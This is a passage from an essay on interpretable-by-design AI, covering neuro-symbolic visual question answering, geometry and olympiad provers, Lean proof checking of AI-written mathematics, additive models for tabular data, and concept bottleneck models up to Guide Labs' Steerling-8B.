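The best-studied systems that use symbols internally answer questions about CLEVR, a 2017 collection of computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A typical question is "How many red things are left of the cube?" *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used one network to find the objects in the picture and list their properties, and another to translate the question into a program. Ordinary Python code then ran the program on the list without using the picture again. Suppose the list is as follows:

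| Object | Colour | Shape | Distance from left edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | sphere | 1 |
| 2 | red | cylinder | 2 |
| 3 | blue | cube | 4 |
| 4 | red | cylinder | 6 |

The program for the question would take all objects, keep the cubes, take the only one, find everything to its left, keep the red things and count them. This selects object 3, then objects 1 and 2, which are both red, so the answer is 2. If the answer is wrong, a person can check whether the object list or the program is at fault, but the two networks that produced them are still opaque.

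Yi and colleagues trained the translating network on 270 example programs, then rewarded it whenever its program gave the right answer to a new question. The system answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. With only 90 example programs to start from, it reached 74.4%.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for example programs. Its system, NS-CL, learns to recognise colours and shapes and to translate questions into programs from pictures paired with questions and answers. It runs its programs on probabilities instead of definite facts. If three objects have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.03 of being red, the count of red objects is their sum, 1.96, close to 2. This count changes smoothly with the probabilities, so automatic differentiation can trace an error in the answer back to the network that recognises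 colours.

### A tenth of the data, and all of it

Mao and colleagues compared NS-CL with two strong neural models of the time, MAC and TbD. MAC learns its own reasoning steps. TbD is given programs, including 700,000 during training, but has to learn how to carry out each operation.

| Model | Accuracy with 10% of the pictures | Accuracy with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| NS-CL | 98.9% | 99.2% |
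| MAC | 67.3% | 98.9% |
| TbD | 54.2% | 99.1% |

With a tenth of the data, MAC made about 30 times as many errors as NS-CL, but with all the data it made only 1.4 times as many. If structure had cut errors by the same factor at both sizes, the ratio would not have changed, so almost all of the benefit of structure on this task appeared when data was scarce. TbD did worst on the small set even though it had the programs. NS-CL probably needed less data because its builders had already written operations such as counting, so it did not have to learn them.

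CLEVR also suits symbolic systems unusually well. Its makers generated the questions from the kind of program these systems use, so a short program can answer every question. Questions that people wrote about the same pictures don't follow CLEVR's templates. Yi and colleagues used these questions to compare their system with IEP, which also writes a program but runs it with a learned network. After training on 100 example programs, the symbolic system scored 60.2% and IEP 38.7%. After training on 18,000, they scored 67.0% and 66.6%.

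Larger scenes were a better test of extrapolation. Mao and colleagues trained models on short questions about pictures with fewer than six objects, then tested them on pictures and questions of any size. NS-CL scored 98.8% and TbD 91.9%. A fixed rule for counting works the same way for ten objects as for five, so it needs no further training.

The symbols gave no such protection when the learned part failed. In another test, the training pictures contained cubes in four colours and cylinders in four others, and the test pictures swapped the colours. The accuracy of Yi and colleagues' system fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, below every neural model they tested. They found that the object network had learned to tell shapes apart by colour. When they gave the shape recogniser grey pictures, accuracy on the swapped colours rose to 98.4%. A readable object list makes a fault like this easier to find.

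A readable program can also be misleading. IEP often reached the right answer from a long, wrong program. After training on 9,000 examples, it recovered only about half of the true programs, while the system with fixed operations recovered 88% after training on 500. Presumably IEP's learned executor could compensate for a bad program, much as the LSTMs compensated for absurd equations in the river models.

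### General models on the same pictures

These results are now out of date, because general vision-language models answer such questions without any training on CLEVR. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) tested three small open models from 2024, which scored between 85% and 94% on CLEVR, while recent symbolic systems trained on it scored above 99%. But on the questions people wrote, one of the general models, InternVL2.5, scored 86%, while the two trained symbolic systems scored about 56%. Specialised systems are therefore still more accurate on the questions they were designed for, but less accurate on questions in ordinary phrasing.

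Natural images are harder for symbolic systems because no short list of shapes and colours can describe a scene such as a street. In 2019, NS-CL matched but did not beat competing neural models on photographs. *Reasoning in Computer Vision*, a 2025 review, concludes that explicit symbols help when the images are clean and the set of possible programs is well defined.

Errors rarely come from the logic itself. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes rules for GQA, a set of questions about more than 100,000 photographs. These rules always give the right answer if the question and the photograph are described perfectly. Yet a different neuro-symbolic system, presented in *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025), answered only 61.9% of GQA questions correctly, though it beat several older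 vision-language models by 10 to 17 points.

General models have not mastered this kind of task either. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets 17 visual tasks that require looking around a picture repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops. In July 2026 the best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models may do better. The exam compared general models only with people, so it doesn't show that a symbolic program would succeed where they failed. Someone would still have to extract the loops from the picture before a program could count them.

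### A deduction engine for geometry

Geometry is better suited to symbolic methods because its rules are exact and its problems are stated in words and labelled points. AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, pairs a symbolic deduction engine with a language model. The engine applies rules of geometry to the known facts until nothing new follows. If it hasn't proved the goal, the language model proposes an extra point or line, and the engine tries again.

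For example, suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates two triangles, ABD and ACD. Their sides match in pairs, so they are congruent and the angles are equal. A person can check each of these steps, but cannot see why the network proposed the midpoint.

Researchers usually score AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. It solved 25. According to *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), silver medallists would on average solve 22.9 and gold medallists 25.9. But the same paper describes a system with no neural network that reached roughly silver level by adding an older algebraic method to the deduction engine.

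The network's contribution looks even smaller given the results in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025). Its system, HAGeo, uses hand-written rules of thumb to choose extra points, and it solved 28 of the 30 problems. A version that added points at random solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry. That version ran on different software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AlphaGeometry's network, but it suggests that the readable engine contributed more than the network to AlphaGeometry's results.

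The engine's language also set a limit that compute could not remove. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the original language could express only 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. AlphaGeometry solved 54% of the problems, and more search could not have taken it past 66%. The other 34% was a floor on the error, in the sense used for scaling laws. The developers lowered this floor by adding more structure to the language, which then covered 88% of the problems. They also improved the network, the search and the engine. After these changes, AlphaGeometry2 solved 84%.

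### Olympiad medals in plain and formal language

The full olympiad has six problems worth seven points each and includes algebra, combinatorics and number theory, which a geometry engine can't handle. In 2024 Google DeepMind combined AlphaGeometry2 with AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. In 2025 it entered a version of its general Gemini model that wrote proofs in plain English.

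| Year | System | Form of the proofs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry2 | Formal | 28 of 42 points (silver) |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini | Plain language | 35 of 42 (gold) |
| 2025 | OpenAI's general reasoning model | Plain language | 35 of 42 (gold) |
| 2025 | Harmonic's Aristotle | Formal (Lean) | 5 of 6 problems (gold level) |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | Probably plain language | 42 of 42 |
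| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | Not stated | 42 of 42 |

OpenAI stressed in its *first proof submissions* that its 2025 model was general-purpose. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that the Chinese company's model got full marks at the olympiad the following July. RedNote's entry is a language model and the olympiad's organisers assessed its solutions, which suggests that the solutions were ordinary written proofs. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

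Formal systems have kept up with general models. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an unofficial test in which an investor gave the 2026 problems to four more models. All four, including one from the start-up Axiom, scored the maximum of 42. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that Axiom's prover translates a problem into Lean and writes a formal proof, while a separate program checks every step. Because both approaches have reached the maximum score, the contest can no longer distinguish between them, but it does show that a general model no longer needs a symbolic engine to win a medal.

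### Proof checking and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians use Lean for a different reason. No one can personally verify every result they rely on, a problem the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". A Lean file contains a theorem's statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from the rules. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it independently, so they don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it.

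On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used.

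None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. A complete formal proof would have exposed the error, because a step that depends on the wrong sign does not follow. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that papers with Lean code are more reliable. All three resulted from a single error, and 55% of the papers had no code, so a randomly placed error would more likely than not have been in a paper without code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

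The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that each of the ten results OpenAI released from Astra in August came with a Lean certificate. More than half of a far larger batch in October had none. Of the 290 theorems that did have Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it proved more.

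### What a checked proof tells its reader

A reader of a checked proof can know that the formal statement follows from its definitions, but must still make sure that the statement means what the paper claims. Xena illustrates this with a version of Fermat's last theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but a similar mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and a correct proof of the easy version would not prove the intended theorem.

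Checking the statement becomes harder as the mathematics grows. Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills thousands of journal pages. The definitions alone take about 5,600 lines of code, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. Anthropic's formal proof of the real Fermat theorem has 13 million lines, or about 260,000 pages at fifty lines a page, and Xena needed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to check it. Every line is readable, but no one will read them all, so a formal proof, like a large decision tree, can be too long for a person to read in full.

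The kernel could also be wrong. In 2026 its developers fixed a bug that made it unsound, meaning that it could accept a false proof. Mathematicians worry less about such errors than about rushing formalisation. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalise the subject but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

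Even a perfect check reveals little about how the model found the proof. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the October proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. These summaries, which OpenAI called reasoning traces, are compressed, and even a full record of the written reasoning needn't match the model's internal computation. The finished proof omits the failed attempts and the reasons for choosing one approach over another. It also doesn't show why the model made progress on this problem but not on the other 3,600 or so that OpenAI gave it. The proof is readable, but the model that produced it is still opaque, so by the definition used here a proof checker does not make the model interpretable by design.

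A proof checker such as Lean makes a model's opacity matter less, but only where people can say exactly what a correct answer is. It can't check whether a medical treatment will work, for example.

### Has structure moved outside the model?

General models now answer the CLEVR questions that once required a built-in program, and they win olympiad medals without a deduction engine. Proof checking has become more useful as models produce more proofs than people can read. These cases are some evidence, but not proof, that as compute grows, structure stops being useful inside the model and remains useful only outside it.

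The best counterexample I know of is Kamali and Kordjamshidi's own system, NePTune, which again uses symbols to compute the answer. A language model writes a Python program for each question. As the program runs, a vision model estimates the probability that each object fits a simple description. To find a brown dog, the program takes the lower of each object's probabilities for "brown" and "dog", then compares the results across objects.

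Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested NePTune on Ref-GTA, where the task is to locate a person in a video game image from a sentence describing them. InternVL2.5 scored 7% alone and 70% inside NePTune.

The program accounts for only part of the gain. NePTune also uses a separate detector to draw boxes around the candidates, so the vision model judges boxes instead of producing coordinates. Florence-2, a neural model specialised in locating objects, scored 59% without any program, which reduces NePTune's lead from 63 points to 11. The benefit also depended on how unfamiliar the images were. On ordinary photographs, the program lowered InternVL2.5's score from 76% to 72%, and adding a verification step raised it to 78%. Another model, Qwen2-VL, did worse on CLEVR with the program (83%) than without it (94%).

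NePTune therefore shows that structure inside the computation still helps, at least for small models on unfamiliar images, but it doesn't show whether this holds at larger scale. It also reports that training a one-billion-parameter model on 1,000 game images raised its score to 33% by the usual method and to 70% when the model was trained through the program. Like the CLEVR result with a tenth of the data, this is a gain on a small dataset. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a leading model from 2026.

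Defenders of neuro-symbolic AI rely on this kind of evidence. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) argues that such systems need less data and generalise directly to more complex scenes, where neural models lose accuracy. Critics have long objected that symbols are brittle and fail in natural situations. Yi and colleagues thought that learned perception removed some of this brittleness, but acknowledged that describing truly new situations symbolically was still hard.

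*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that large general models have removed the need to train a special network to recognise symbols, and that the remaining difficulty is deciding which symbols and program to use. General models make mistakes here too, and the paper shows ChatGPT writing the wrong code for a CLEVR question. They also write code better in some languages than in others. In Kamali and Kordjamshidi's tests, 97% to 99% of NePTune's Python programs ran without an error, compared with 23% to 70% for systems that used specialised logical languages.

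I think this middle position fits the evidence best. Models trained with more data and compute have mostly replaced hand-designed methods for translating pictures and sentences into symbols, which were always approximate. Exact rules, such as those for counting or checking a proof, remain useful, and general models increasingly write the programs that apply them. Reading such a program explains an answer only if the program determines that answer. In NePTune, the answer is whatever the program returns. A chatbot that runs code and then writes its reply freely can give an answer that doesn't follow from the code's result, so a person who reads the code may still not know where the answer came from.

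## Additive models and the argument from noise

General models have overtaken symbolic systems on questions people write about pictures, but there is a stronger case that readable models can keep up on tables. In a table, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is a fact about it. Hospitals, banks and courts keep much of their data in this form. Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues argue that readable models can match opaque ones on most such data because the outcomes are noisy, meaning they depend partly on chance.

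### Adding up a patient's risk

Additive models, which give each column its own curve and add up the values, are among the most accurate readable models for tables. When the outcome is a yes or a no, the sum s is usually the log-odds, which gives a probability through

p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to predict whether a patient will die within 30 days. For one patient, a doctor reads these invented values off the plots:

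| Term | Patient's value | Contribution to s |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −3.0 |
| Age | 82 | +1.1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 95 | +0.8 |
| Blood oxygen | 97% | −0.2 |
| Age and blood pressure together | 82 and 95 | +0.3 |

The sum is −1.0, so the predicted risk is about 27%. The last row is a pairwise term, which depends on two columns together and can be printed by the hospital as a heat map. Without it, the predicted risk would be 21%. The blood pressure curve can rise at both ends, since very low and very high pressure are both dangerous. A linear model would have to make the risk rise or fall steadily as pressure increases.

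The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a popular additive model, starts with flat curves and cycles through the columns, correcting one curve slightly at a time to reduce the remaining error. Boosted-tree models such as LightGBM and CatBoost also add up many small corrections. But each correction is a decision tree that can combine several columns, so nobody can plot the result as a few curves.

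### The argument in five steps

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict. He also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect makes the conflict disappear. With the papers it builds on, the argument runs as follows:

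1. Chance in the outcomes limits how accurate any model can be.
2. When outcomes are noisy, many different models come close to that limit. These models form the Rashomon set.
3. A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model.
4. A readable model can therefore match an opaque one.
5. More data will not change this.

Rudin writes that complex neural networks have made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't", but doesn't state the last step in those words.

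Some of the support comes from practice. Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the 1880s, and found that boosting did no better than logistic regression, a linear model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that three rules about age and past crimes predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial model with more than 130 inputs. An additive model also won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring contest whose organisers had asked for black boxes with explanations.

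### Which steps have proofs

The limit on accuracy follows from arithmetic. Suppose chance flips each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ. A model whose error would be e without the flips then has an error of

e·(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)·ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·e

If ρ is 0.2, no model can have an expected error below 20%. Two models with errors of 5% and 10% before the flips have errors of 23% and 26% after them, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. Noise of this kind reduces the differences between models' errors, which supports the second step.

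In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe another route, through the analyst's choices. They prove that noise raises the variance of a model's loss, and that higher variance loosens an upper bound on overfitting. An analyst who sees overfitting will choose a simpler class of models, such as shallower decision trees. In a simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is nearly as good as the best one, which they prove for decision trees under certain assumptions and support with experiments on 19 datasets. Only experiments support the claim about the analyst's choice. As the researchers flipped more outcomes in four datasets, standard validation picked shallower trees. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets (the sets of nearly optimal models) depends mostly on experiments.

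The third step needs the strongest assumptions. In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) first assume that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are nearly optimal, a sample of 526 is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. But they call this example artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random. A more realistic theorem assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, which is much of what the argument has to show. They also say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

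That assumption fails, for example, if patients are in danger when they take exactly one of two drugs and safe when they take neither or both. If the four groups are equally large, the best sum of two curves predicts the same risk for everyone. Adding a pairwise term solves this, but pairwise terms would also fail on the same kind of pattern across three drugs. Randomly flipping some outcomes would weaken the pattern without making it additive.

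The 2019 experiments also used a loose standard. Across 38 datasets, Semenova and colleagues counted every model within five percentage points of the best as equally good. By that standard, a model with a 15% error rate is as good as one with a 10% error rate, even though it makes 50% more mistakes.

### Why more data could matter

In the 2018 article, Rudin attributed large Rashomon sets to finite data, which suggests that the sets shrink as data grow. An error rate of about 25%, measured on 500 patients, has a standard error of roughly two percentage points, so a hospital could hardly distinguish a model with 23% error from one with 26%. With 50,000 patients, the standard error is 0.2 points, and the difference is obvious.

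The bound on overfitting from 2023 points the same way. Its main term is

√(2σ²·log(|R|/δ)/n)

where σ² is the variance that noise increases, |R| is the number of models in the Rashomon set, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of rows. A hundred times as many rows cut this term to a tenth, which leaves the analyst with less reason to choose a simple model.

Adding rows removes neither the limit set by noise nor the approximation error of a model that is too simple, such as the three-point disadvantage in the example with random flips. Noise narrows the gap between simple and complex models, but nobody has proved that noise closes it, so the fifth step is a conjecture.

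### Benchmarks on tables

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) chose 51 datasets with 500 to 250,000 training rows from 1,053 candidates. For most models, they tried about 200 settings and averaged the predictions of the best ones. For each dataset, they calculated how much lower the best method's error was than each model's. The table gives each model's average gap.

| Model | Type | Average gap to the best method | Elo |
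|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 6.4% | 1569 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 7.6% | 1489 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 8.3% | 1532 |
| EBM | Additive, with pairwise terms | 14.4% | 1292 |
| Random forest | Average of many trees | 14.9% | 1201 |
| Linear model | One coefficient per column | 30.6% | 919 |

These averages imply that the additive model's error was roughly 7% higher than LightGBM's and 9% higher than RealMLP's. It was far better than the linear model, so Rudin is right that Breiman's conflict looks much worse if "simple" means linear. Still, the Elo ratings imply that the additive model would beat LightGBM only about one time in five.

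A 7% gap could also understate the difference. If noise accounted for 80% of LightGBM's error, the additive model's avoidable error would be 35% higher than LightGBM's.

The additive model's average rank was 20.6, much worse than the 15.0 of tuned XGBoost, another version of boosted trees. On a harmonic average, which gives more weight to a method's best results, it was slightly ahead, at 11.6 against 12.1, so it must have ranked near the top on some datasets and far behind on others. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 readable models on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at predicting categories.

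Additive models fare better in a larger benchmark. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model with smooth curves on 300 datasets. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. These ranks don't show how large the differences in error were.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested predictions for unfamiliar cases. They used a search program to find a connected region of cases that was hard to predict from the rest, removed it from the training data, and tested the models on it. On 18 of 22 datasets, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. Its average advantage was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the mean, but two datasets account for more than half of that. The median advantage was 0.12.

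The smoothness of the curves may explain this better than their additivity. LightGBM predicts in steps, so across a gap in the data it tends to repeat the value from the gap's edge, while a smooth curve continues its trend. The comparison included no smooth opaque model. An EBM also has stepped curves, so it may not share the advantage.

### Pretrained table models

The newest competitors are neural networks trained in advance on many other tables, often artificial ones. Such a model takes a hospital's whole training table as input and predicts new cases without further training. In a ranking of 37 methods on TabArena's datasets, *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives the pretrained model TabFM 1883 Elo points and tuned LightGBM 1483, so TabFM should win about ten of every eleven comparisons with LightGBM. The additive model lost to LightGBM about four times in five in 2025. Ratings from separate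 rankings can't be combined exactly, but the additive model would probably lose to TabFM on nearly every table.

These models are still improving. In October 2026, EXAONE-Tabular was just behind TabFM. In November, *TabAbax* (2026) listed another model, Kumo-Tabular, more than 200 points ahead of EXAONE-Tabular.

Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a model could earn a high rating from many tiny improvements. According to *TabFM* (2026), TabFM and EXAONE-Tabular had nearly the same Elo on classification, but TabFM's average gap to the best method was 6.1% and EXAONE-Tabular's was 9.5%. Rudin could reply that many of the wins over readable models are too small to matter in a hospital.

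Even so, pretrained models weaken the argument from noise, because their results show that different methods can perform similarly without having reached the limit set by chance. In 2025 the best boosted trees, neural networks and other methods had similar scores on TabArena, yet a year later pretrained models beat them on most of the same tables.

Pretraining also weakens the argument that noise leads to simple models. Semenova and colleagues assume that an analyst with noisy data switches to a simpler model class because complex models overfit. A pretrained model has learned from other tables which patterns are likely, so it can be complex without overfitting a small table. Erickson and colleagues found that TabPFNv2, an earlier pretrained model, led by a large margin on the 33 datasets with at most 10,000 training rows and 500 columns. One would expect a simple structure to help most on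 small tables like these.

### Does the gap grow with the number of rows?

Nobody seems to have directly measured whether additive models stay competitive as data grows, by training additive and opaque models on growing samples of the same tables and fitting curves to their errors. The benchmarks average over tables that differ in subject and noise as well as size, and TabArena leaves out tables with more than 250,000 training rows.

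The closest available evidence suggests that whether additive models stay competitive depends on what they are compared with. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes them as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small tables, but less accurate where the outcome depends on interactions among many columns. If so, the advantage of a network trained from scratch should grow with the number of rows, because the network needs data to learn those interactions. A pretrained model is probably more accurate than an additive model even with few rows.

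### How many curves can a person read?

The accurate additive models in these benchmarks are harder to read than the ones Rudin recommends. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, and notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The model from Dimitriadis and colleagues uses every column and every pair of columns, so for d columns it has d curves and d(d − 1)/2 surfaces. Ten columns produce 55 plots and a hundred produce 5,050, so the model, like a large decision tree, soon becomes too big to read as a whole.

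The surfaces also contributed to the accuracy, since a version with only single-column curves did worse on all the datasets the researchers tried. Some surfaces had steep slopes in regions with no data, so a reader could mistake an artifact of the fitting for a medical fact.

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces learned by EBMs are too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a bell shape that can be lopsided. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairwise terms. This suggests that much of the irregularity is unnecessary, although six datasets is a small sample. However, in the comparison of 16 readable methods, those that kept models small by explicitly minimising the number of terms took significantly longer to train.

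### Pixels, sound and text

In the 2018 article, Rudin limits the claim to data whose columns already carry meaning, and names images and speech as fields where the choice of algorithm does affect accuracy. Centuries of medicine produced measurements such as blood pressure, so much of the work of finding useful features is done before training begins. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in determining whether a photograph contains a chair, and moving the camera slightly changes which pixels show the chair. An additive model with a curve for each of a million pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable.

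In 2025 Rudin instead attributed the difference to noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the outcome involves no chance, and complex models can keep improving. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) likewise says the argument does not apply when a complicated function produces exact outcomes.

Noise and meaningful columns often go together, but a problem can be noisy without having meaningful columns. Predicting the next word is noisy by the definition in Rudin's essay, since the same text can continue in many ways, although Rudin counts language among the problems without noise. Large networks still far outperform other models at this task. Predicting from a scan whether someone will have a stroke within five years also combines a noisy outcome with raw pixels, and a model that adds up a separate curve for each pixel would not predict strokes well.

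These cases suggest that interpretable models stay competitive more because the columns are meaningful than because the data are noisy. The argument in Rudin's 2025 essay does require, besides noise, that simple functions can represent the complex ones well enough. Simple functions of columns such as blood pressure and age often meet that condition. Simple functions of pixels do not, and a model for images, sound or text has to learn its features first. A readable formula built on those features helps only if people can tell what each one means.

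## Models that predict through named concepts

The builders of a concept bottleneck define what its features mean by writing a list of concepts before training. Researchers first tried this on small image datasets. In 2026 the company Guide Labs applied a looser version to language models and fitted scaling laws to both their loss and their readability, so its study is one of the few direct tests of interpretability by design at scale.

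### From a photograph to a species

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) built a bird classifier of this kind from 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 named features such as black wings.

Suppose the network predicts the species from a weighted sum of the feature scores, using invented weights. A crow's total is 2 × (black wings) − 1 × (red shoulder), and a red-winged blackbird's is 1 × (black wings) + 3 × (red shoulder). If the network scores a photograph 1.0 for black wings and 0.1 for a red shoulder, the crow gets 1.9 and the blackbird 1.3, so the network predicts crow. A birdwatcher who sees a red shoulder in the photograph can change the 0.1 to 1. The crow's total then becomes 1 and the blackbird's 4, so the prediction changes to blackbird. Koh and colleagues consider this ability to intervene a main strength of the design.

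The loss has two terms:

L = L_species + λ·L_concepts

The architecture forces the predicted species to depend on the 112 units, which is a hard constraint. The units' meaning is a soft constraint, because only the second term pushes them to match their names. Koh and colleagues trained models with several values of λ and, among those that still detected the concepts well, kept the one with the best species accuracy, which for the birds had a λ of 0.01. They report that the bottleneck's accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks on the birds and on x-rays graded for osteoarthritis.

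### What the list leaves out

A fixed list of concepts can raise the lowest error rate a model can reach. Suppose the 200 species are equally common, and ten of them form five pairs whose members have identical entries on the list. A classifier given only the correct entries cannot distinguish the two species in a pair, so it gets half of those birds wrong. That is 2.5% of all birds, and more photographs will not lower it.

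The bird benchmark can hardly reveal such a floor because of how researchers prepare its labels. Of the 312 original features, they keep the 112 that occur in at least ten species. They then take a majority vote within each species. As *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains, if more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets it. The vote removes noise and raises accuracy, but it gives each species a fixed code of 112 yes-or-no answers. A network that recovers the code has identified the species, unless two species share a code. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) warns that this averaging introduces artefacts.

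Some photographs even have labels for features that nobody can see in them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had to tell two kinds of sparrow apart. The researchers had to leave out photographs in which the bird faced away or something hid its chest. A network trained on the full collection still has to predict the chest pattern of a bird photographed from behind. Presumably it identifies the species from other cues and then predicts the features that go with it, whereas a reader would assume that it predicts the features first and uses them to identify the species.

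The x-rays are a better test because two patients with the same grade can have different concept labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used 36,369 x-rays with ten concepts. But doctors can use those ten concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly define it and the error floor should be low. Both tasks therefore favour the bottleneck, and good results on them are weak evidence about large sets of everyday categories, for which few people have a list of concepts that distinguishes every category from the others.

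### How unnamed information gets through

Builders can remove the floor by adding a side channel of unnamed units. In the five-pair example, one extra unit that distinguishes the two members of each pair would be enough, but a reader could no longer explain every prediction from the named features.

Named units can also carry information their names don't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species of sparrow both have a yellow eyebrow. The eyebrow unit might learn to output 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other. A reader would take both scores to mean "yellow eyebrow", but the final step could multiply the difference by 100 and use it to separate the species. The formula still shows exactly how the score affects the prediction, but the label describes only part of what the score encodes. Guide Labs gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also encodes gender.

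Leakage lowers the prediction error, so training encourages it when the penalty on the concept scores is small. The penalty may well be small with a λ of 0.01, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* acknowledges that results depend heavily on this weight. One remedy is to train the final step on the correct labels instead of the network's own scores, so that it cannot learn to use small differences between those scores. But then the final step is not trained to handle the network's mistakes, and any lower limit that the concept list places on the error returns.

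Competitive accuracy cannot show that the named concepts were sufficient, because the network may have passed other information through them.

### Steerling-8B and its three-part sum

Guide Labs announced an eight-billion-parameter language model in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), and the technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in June. The company has a commercial interest in the results. Its co-founder and chief executive, Julius Adebayo, is the report's last author, and his *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024) presents models of this kind as the company's alternative to opaque AI.

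Nobody had a list of concepts broad enough for general text, so Guide Labs generated one. A language model wrote tags for 44 million short passages, and software grouped similar tags into clusters. The language model then rated the clusters for coherence and named the ones that passed. After merging near-duplicates, the company had 33,732 labels, including "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine". A smaller model used them to annotate about 11 billion passages. These annotations are noisy. A language model gave the predicted labels an average rating of 2.94 on a five-point scale where 3 means "moderately present".

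The annotations say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. Steerling-8B therefore estimates a probability p for each token and combines them as

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If a concept's probabilities at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. Training compares this number with the passage's label.

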